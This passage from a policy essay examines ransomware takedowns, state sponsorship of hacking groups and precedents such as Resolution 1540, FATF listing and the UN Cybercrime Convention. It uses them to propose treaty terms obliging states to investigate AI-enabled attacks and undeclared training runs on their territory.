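No state is known to have carried out a MAIM attack, but governments have been punishing hackers for more than a decade, and the best figures on the effects come from action against ransomware gangs. In December 2023 American police disrupted the ALPHV gang, also known as BlackCat. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Cronos with the FBI, Europol and police from more than ten countries. They seized the LockBit gang's websites and servers, arrested affiliates, froze cryptocurrency and exposed its internal data.

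FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury, counts the ransomware incidents that banks and other firms report to it (*Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024*, 2025). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates the payments that gangs received worldwide.

| Year | Incidents (FinCEN) | Payments (FinCEN) | Payments (Chainalysis) | Share of victims who paid (Chainalysis) |
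|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | – | – | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | – | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million so far | 28.8% |

In the year after the two operations, payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third, while the number of incidents fell by only 2 per cent. The difference makes sense if the police had hit the biggest earners, and ALPHV and LockBit did take in more than any other gangs between 2022 and 2024, at about $395 million and $252 million. But one year's fall is weak evidence, because incidents had also fallen by 14 per cent in 2022 and then risen by 25 per cent in 2023. The total paid in 2024 was also still the third highest since FinCEN's records began in 2013.

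LockBit did not recover. Chatham House found that its activity had dropped sharply and that affiliates no longer trusted it, although some observers took the new website it put up after the raid as proof that the raid had failed. A gang that rents out ransomware depends on that trust, because affiliates tell it their names and victims and give it a share of the money. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranked LockBit 35th among ransomware groups, down from first in its 2024 report, and put Qilin at the top.

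Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign by Europol, the FBI and several countries, instead targets suppliers of the malware that criminals use to break into networks before deploying ransomware. In May 2025 the police forces involved arrested leaders of several malware families and seized their servers, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The campaign did not create a shortage of access to victims' networks. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and the company that collected the figures described an "oversupply" of cheap access of limited use. Endgame may still have kept the price from falling further.

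Operation Eastwood, the July 2025 action against NoName057(16), involved 19 countries. According to CSIS, it disrupted more than 100 servers and led to two arrests and seven arrest warrants. The group had an estimated 4,000 volunteers, so at most about one in 450 was arrested or named in a warrant, too small a risk to deter a volunteer who knew the odds. The authorities also warned volunteers about their criminal liability, and believed that some of the less committed ones dropped out, though nobody has verified how many. CSIS expected the group to regroup, and Chatham House found that pro-Russian attacks of this kind continued.

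In 2025, gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks than in 2024, but total payments barely changed. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the median payment rose by 368 per cent, to nearly $60,000. Chainalysis attributes the low payment rate partly to companies restoring their systems faster and regulators discouraging ransom payments. Unlike arrests, which make attacks riskier for gangs, these changes make them less profitable. The police also deserve some credit for the low payment rate, because the gangs they broke up left behind many small groups whose software is so poor that victims can unlock their files without paying.

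Ransomware attacks kept rising in 2026. The security company NCC counted 1,073 victims in August alone (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*). Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September, the most in any quarter on record (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives a figure of almost 3,000 for the same quarter. The counts differ because each company collects its own data. They also somewhat overstate the growth in attacks, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, and more victims now refuse.

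The market has also fragmented. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports a finding by Check Point, another security company, that the ten largest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity in that quarter, a record low. This makes attribution harder. When LockBit dominated the market, investigators could study one organisation for years. A state that wants to pass off an attack as crime can now use one of dozens of new names that nobody has studied, and hide the attack among a larger volume of ordinary crime.

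### Why sponsors have changed less than gangs

Chatham House concludes that police operations can deter hackers in the short term, but that there is no public evidence that takedowns, charges or sanctions have changed Russia's strategic reliance on proxies. The figures mostly support this, with two qualifications. The effect on LockBit has been more than short-term, since its collapse has lasted well over a year, although other gangs have taken its place. The lack of public evidence also does not prove that Russia's reliance on proxies is unchanged, because a decision in Moscow to task fewer gangs would be secret, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the takedowns.

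Individual hackers face more risk than they once did. Victoria Dubranova's extradition showed that people who work with Russian groups are not safe everywhere, and police in South Korea and Italy arrested Russians linked to the Phobos ransomware, who were then extradited. Hackers living in Russia are safe as long as they stay there, though an indictment may stop them from travelling abroad. In October 2024, a Ukrainian court sentenced two members of an FSB-backed group in their absence for more than 5,000 attacks. Amin Stigal, whom American prosecutors accuse of setting up servers for the GRU, is still at large.

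Sanctions have been weaker still. Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers and three units in July 2025, but people like them often have few assets in the West to freeze. The EU has had a graduated set of responses since 2017 but underuses it because its members struggle to agree. Governments have expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats since 2022, mostly over espionage and the war rather than any particular cyber-attack. When Germany expelled a suspected military intelligence officer in January 2026, Russia expelled a German diplomat in return. Chatham House thinks sanctions may be most useful for showing what Western governments will not accept, but is unsure whether that deters anyone.

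Weak attribution explains only part of this. Western governments have repeatedly and confidently named GRU units, so the chance that they will blame Russia for a major attack is fairly high. But the penalties are too small. An asset freeze on a few officers does the Russian state very little harm, and even a near-certain penalty will not deter an attack if the gain is ten times as large.

Deterrence also depends on how likely a state is to be punished if it is innocent. Russia has been under heavy sanctions since it invaded Ukraine, and it would remain under them even if its hackers stopped. Dmitry Peskov's remark that Russia has learned to live with tens of thousands of restrictions was partly bravado, but it also describes a state with little left to lose by hacking. In 2015, by contrast, the sanctions that Washington was preparing against Chinese companies had not taken effect, and Xi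 could still avoid them by making a promise.

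## Treaty terms that do not depend on proving sponsorship

An AI agreement could avoid much of the difficulty of proving sponsorship by requiring more of states than a promise not to attack. Each state could also promise to take reasonable steps against AI-enabled attacks and undeclared training runs that use its territory, its data centres or models hosted by its companies, and to investigate when another state reports one. A state that failed to act would break this promise, whoever had ordered the attack or training run. This resembles due diligence, but a treaty would bind every state that signed it, including those that deny due diligence is a rule of customary law.

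Drafters could go further and hold A responsible for every attack from its territory, even those it had tried hard to prevent. B would have less to prove, but the threat of punishment would deter A less. If B punishes A equally whether or not A was involved, A gains nothing by staying out. If the treaty instead required A to investigate attacks, an innocent A could always comply and avoid punishment.

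In the earlier example, using the gang raised A's expected penalty by 6, less than the 10 it gained from the blackout. Suppose A also faces a penalty of 10 for failing to investigate, and that it would fail 60 per cent of the time if it were the sponsor and 10 per cent of the time if it were innocent. Attacking then raises its expected penalty by another 5 (0.50 × 10). The total of 11 is just enough to deter A, although the new penalty is only a third as large as the one for sponsorship.

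### Duties to legislate

The UN Security Council took this approach to weapons of mass destruction in *Resolution 1540* (2004), passed less than three months after A.Q. Khan's televised confession. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states. It ordered them to refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such efforts and control the relevant materials at home.

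"Any form of support" covers far more than effective control. If an AI agreement used the same words, A would breach it by giving the gang money and tools, even if the gang chose its own victims. B would still need evidence of the support to prove that breach, but not to show that A had never passed the required laws.

By August 2025, 185 states had sent a first report on their compliance with Resolution 1540 and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). Only two states sent further information in the roughly 16 months the briefing covers. Feakes (2022), then head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, told a review meeting that in 2022 states had on record 61 per cent of the possible measures for nuclear, 58 per cent for chemical and 50 per cent for biological weapons. These percentages include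 measures that may not be enforced, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is older and covers more places. It requires each party to prevent prohibited work "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere", according to the text reproduced on the UN disarmament office's page *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*. In an AI agreement, "under its control anywhere" would cover a training run that a ministry hides with a front company abroad, though B would have to prove the control.

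The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can call for a meeting of the parties or complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing Ukraine and the United States over biological laboratories in Ukraine. Its complaint to the Council that October was the first by any party. UNODA records that the Council did not adopt Russia's draft resolution. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, describes a treaty without effective implementation as "essentially just a declaration of intent".

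Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to the state itself, and to back this with criminal law. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported such legislation, and 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, according to the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025). A separate OPCW (2025) document notes that both figures had risen by only two in a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need more than 30 years to cover all the basic measures, although the convention has been in force since 1997.

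A state can also have good laws and still cheat. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that Syria's former government may have used more than a hundred undeclared sites for chemical weapons work, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The new government is now helping inspectors with these sites. Russia, too, has laws against hacking, and its courts convicted members of REvil of payment card fraud. Parties to an AI agreement would therefore have to judge both a state's laws and what it does about a particular attack or data centre.

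### Listing states that do not enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, judges how countries enforce their laws as well as the laws themselves. Assessors from other countries review each member, and FATF publishes two lists of states that fall short. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their failings by set dates. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or financial restrictions to countries on the "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea. FATF's standards are not a treaty, and much of the penalty comes from banks that become wary of doing business with a listed country.

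Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. Other governments had long accused its intelligence service of sponsoring militant groups, which Pakistan denied. FATF required Pakistan to investigate and prosecute people who financed terrorism, a demand that did not depend on settling that dispute. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Pakistan also needed foreign loans and better relations with Washington at the time, so the listing may not fully explain the conviction. The listing is still the closest precedent for pushing a suspected sponsor to act against its alleged proxies without first proving the sponsorship.

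FATF has been less firm with larger countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put Russia on either list over the next two years, despite Ukraine's requests. Members decide by consensus, so a country with enough allies can avoid a listing.

In an AI agreement, cloud companies and chip suppliers could take the role of the banks and check customers from a listed state more closely. This might work against a state that rents its compute abroad, but it would have much less effect on the United States or China, where most of the largest computing clusters are.

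### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The newest precedent, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, deals directly with hacking. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries have signed and three have ratified, but the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States has not signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the first signatories, and Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam as the three countries that have ratified. Russia, which originally proposed the convention, planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*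 (2026).

The Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention already had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), but neither Russia nor China has joined it. The UN convention therefore appeals to B mainly because A might be a party.

If both were parties, B could ask A to preserve data on a server in A for at least 60 days and send the request to a contact point that A must staff around the clock. If the data showed that the attack had passed through a third country, A would have to give B enough information to identify the provider there. If A refused to extradite a gang member solely because he was its national, it would have to submit his case to its own prosecutors without undue delay. These terms are in the text published by the Council of the European Union.

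The same text lets A, even if it is the sponsor, refuse to preserve data or give legal assistance if it considers that this would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". A must consult B before refusing legal assistance and give reasons, but A decides what would harm its interests. Unless the two states have a separate legal assistance treaty, B also needs A's consent to use the evidence in any proceedings not named in its request. B could therefore use A's evidence to prosecute the gang but would probably need A's permission to use it in a treaty dispute with A. All three ratifying states have also opted out of the provision that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

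### A deadline for answering

An AI agreement could borrow the convention's contact points and preservation rule and add deadlines for A to investigate and reply. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party ten days to answer another's request for clarification. An AI agreement might give A one day to preserve records, ten days to identify who rented the servers, and 60 days to report its investigators' findings.

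Past cases suggest these times are reasonable if A is willing. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. Russia took seven months after the Geneva summit to raid REvil, so the deadline should apply to the report, with more time allowed for arrests.

If the agreement sets a deadline for replying, A breaches it by staying silent, but A could get around this by replying on time that its police found nothing. The agreement could therefore require A to list the records its investigators examined and the people they questioned, and to hand over copies of the preserved data. B could also test the reply by withholding one server address that it knows the gang used. If A's report omits that address, A has either investigated badly or hidden something. B could then show that the investigation was poor without an informer inside A's intelligence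 service.

### A joint technical body

B and A are unlikely to trust each other's investigators, so the parties could set up a body to examine the evidence for both. The OPCW is the nearest model. It can investigate alleged chemical attacks, carry out a challenge inspection of one party at another's request, and send samples to a network of designated laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests (United Nations, 2025). No party requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments are reluctant to use the strongest tools available to them.

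Digital evidence is easier to share than a soil sample, because laboratories in several countries can each examine an identical copy. But B, the victim, collects the evidence and could edit it before sharing it. B could reduce this doubt by giving the joint body a digital fingerprint of its files soon after the attack. The fingerprint would show whether B changed the files later, but not whether they were genuine when it was made.

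Such a body could identify servers and software, but it would rarely learn who gave the orders, because B would not share intercepted messages with an organisation that has staff from A. This matters less if the agreement depends only on whether the attack came through A's territory or A's hosted models, which technicians can often determine.

Powerful states could still block an international body that investigated AI attacks. In 2015 the Security Council and the OPCW set up a joint team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate that autumn. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. An AI body that decided by majority would be harder to close down, but the United States and China might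 refuse to join one that they could not block.

### Developers' misuse logs

The companies that host AI models often have the best record of an attack. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who have tried to misuse models. This could include examples of their prompts and the models' answers, patterns of behaviour, likely aims, and the names of suspected individuals or groups.

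Logs could help B show that an AI agent carried out the attack, which victims find difficult. They could also reveal other victims. The duty would apply to B as well. If the gang in A had used a model hosted by a company in B, B would have to obtain and preserve that company's records, and A could ask to see them.

If B tells A which accounts it has linked to the gang, an officer in A who sponsors the gang can warn it, much as the FSB officers allegedly gave Belan information about investigations. B could first send the logs to the joint body and tell A only what A needed to preserve. None of this would help if the gang ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A stolen access key could also make an innocent customer look like the attacker.

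### Responses that rise with confidence

B's response could also depend on how sure it is that A is guilty. If acting against an innocent A would be *L* times as bad as failing to act against a guilty one, B should act when the probability of guilt is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The thresholds of one half and two thirds in the Bayesian example follow this rule. Milder steps have a smaller *L*, so B can take them at a lower probability of guilt. The values below are invented.

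| Step B can take | *L* | Probability of sponsorship needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask A to preserve records and answer | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Ask the joint body to investigate | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Stop sharing information with A | 1 | 0.50 |
| Take countermeasures against A | 3 | 0.75 |
| Withdraw from the agreement | 9 | 0.90 |

When B put the probability of sponsorship at 0.3, it could ask A for an answer and call in the joint body. The informer's report raised the probability to 0.63, which would allow B to stop sharing information. When B's analysts realised that a third state might have fed the informer his story, the probability fell to 0.46 and B would have to resume sharing. If the doubts about the informer were removed and an independent clue of equal strength appeared, the probability would be 0.87 and B could take countermeasures.

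These steps would let B respond early without taking drastic action on a guess. But ministers who wanted to punish A could press their analysts to report more confidence that A was responsible, so the joint body should publish its own assessment of the technical evidence. A might also plan operations to keep B's confidence just below a threshold. A harder problem is that having a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, as Baliga and colleagues found, so B would have to commit in advance to the heavier steps as well as the light ones.

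### The US–China incident channel

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 contains none of these four terms in its published form. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions a duty to reply, a deadline, shared evidence or a consequence for ignoring a call.

B could still send its request through the channel, and a deadline would be the simplest term to add. The two governments could agree on a short list of events that require a call, such as an AI agent attacking a power company, and on how soon the other side must preserve records. Log-sharing looks harder. According to EconoTimes, Chan expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hold it back.

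### The gang in state A under these terms

B would now have less to prove after the blackout.

| Question | Promise not to attack | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI agent carry out the attack? | B must prove it | Reasonable grounds are enough for B to make a request |
| Who was responsible? | B must identify the gang | B must show that people, servers or hosted models in A took part |
| Did the gang act for A? | B must prove it | B need not show it |
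| What did A do afterwards? | It affects only how convincing the denial is | B must show that A missed the deadline or gave a false or inadequate answer |

If A ordered the attack, paid the gang or protected it, A must either hand over people who may talk about its officers or break the agreement. If A's police merely ignored the gang, or A had never heard of it, A can keep the agreement if its police start work when B's request arrives. The duty therefore lets B distinguish a sponsor from a negligent or innocent state by how A responds.

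A could sacrifice part of the gang, for example by arresting four junior members, who would confess and say they had acted alone, as Khan did. B would have to accept their story unless it had contrary evidence. A would still lose something, because other gangs would learn that its protection ends when a foreign government makes a request. Some would want more money for the next job, and some might keep records of their instructions as insurance.

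B might also get less than it wanted, because a breach of the duty to investigate is less serious than an attack. The International Court of Justice ordered no compensation from Serbia for failing to prevent genocide. An AI agreement could set a payment in advance for failing to answer. It could also allow an arbitration panel to draw conclusions from A's refusal to produce records, as Vice-President Al-Khasawneh wanted the judges in the Bosnia case to do.

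In the case of a hidden training run, A would have to account for every covered chip on its territory, whether the ministry or a front company had rented it. If the chips were in a third country that had joined the agreement, that country would have to account for them instead. If it had not joined, B would still have to prove that A controlled the company.

### Objections and replies

A duty that applies without proof of sponsorship could punish poor countries for lacking money and trained staff. By June 2025, 24 states had submitted 33 requests for help with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and the OPCW blames some errors in national reports on poor record-keeping. The duty would therefore have to depend on what each state is able to do, but a sponsor could then pretend to be weak. One remedy is to treat asking for help as compliance. If a state says it has no experts and then turns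 away experts from the joint body, its excuse becomes much less believable.

Governments could also use a duty to police hackers as an excuse for surveillance. In the *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), published by epicenter.works, campaign groups objected that the convention obliges states to create broad powers of electronic surveillance for crimes well beyond hacking. The EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, warned that the convention could help governments pursue dissidents, activists and journalists abroad.

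China wants an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, while Russia's draft covers extremism and offences involving historical content, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026) in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*. Britain wants states to show first that the convention and other existing agreements leave a real gap. Anjum and Abdalla also report that negotiators failed in January 2026 to agree on how far civil society groups could take part in the convention's meetings.

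An AI agreement could reduce this danger by covering only large training runs and attacks on computer systems, not online speech. Developers could share logs only from accounts linked to a reported attack. States also need the right to refuse requests aimed at someone's political opinions, as the UN convention allows. State A could misuse that right to shelter the gang by calling its members political activists, so an independent panel would have to review refusals.

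Powerful states could refuse to be investigated. The Security Council's permanent members can veto action against themselves, and the United States might not want to explain an operation by one of the companies it has licensed to attack foreign criminals. Refusal would not prove sponsorship. If a guilty A would refuse 90 per cent of the time and an innocent A, protecting its secrets, 45 per cent, a refusal would raise B's estimate of the probability that A was the sponsor only from 0.3 to 0.46. Under the duty, B could treat the refusal itself as a breach and ask its allies to respond. That may be enough against a medium-sized country, but nobody has found a way to make the United States or China hand over its records.

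Attackers could also stage incidents to frame a party. A third state might rent servers in A, attack B from them, and hope that B's demands damage relations or force A to reveal its secrets. The duty handles this better than a promise not to attack, because B's first step is to ask A for records, which may show who rented the servers. A could give sensitive files to the joint body instead of to B. States can also make accusations for political effect, so the agreement would need to require some evidence before the deadline for answering a request begins.

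### American and Chinese views

The Brookings proposals mainly address groups that threaten both countries, and none includes terms as demanding as these. Chan's other main suggestion is common limits on what models will do, so that attackers cannot switch to the more permissive country's models. Michael O'Hanlon supports basic safety standards and sharing information about dangerous groups, but thinks such measures will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. A proxy attack would violate that condition.

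The Chinese authors are more hopeful about gradual progress. Qi Haotian would begin with limited exchanges between regulators and research institutions, joint discussions of hypothetical incidents, and similar safety practices in both countries, letting trust grow as the two sides work together. Qi also wants rules that do not hold back poorer countries, and help for countries that lack the means to enforce them. These aims fit better with a duty to act than with a strict liability rule.

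Zheng Lefeng comes closest to proposing that states answer for their territory. Zheng credits the nuclear non-proliferation system with making governments regulate the companies and people under their jurisdiction, and wants the UN to clarify states' responsibilities for preventing the misuse of AI. Zheng also thinks an agreement between the United States and China is too narrow, since attackers can move to whichever country regulates least. But Zheng's aim is to keep dangerous AI from non-state groups without limiting either country's own AI development. Under an agreement with that aim, B could ask A about the gang that attacked B's power company but not about a training run that A's ministry had ordered.
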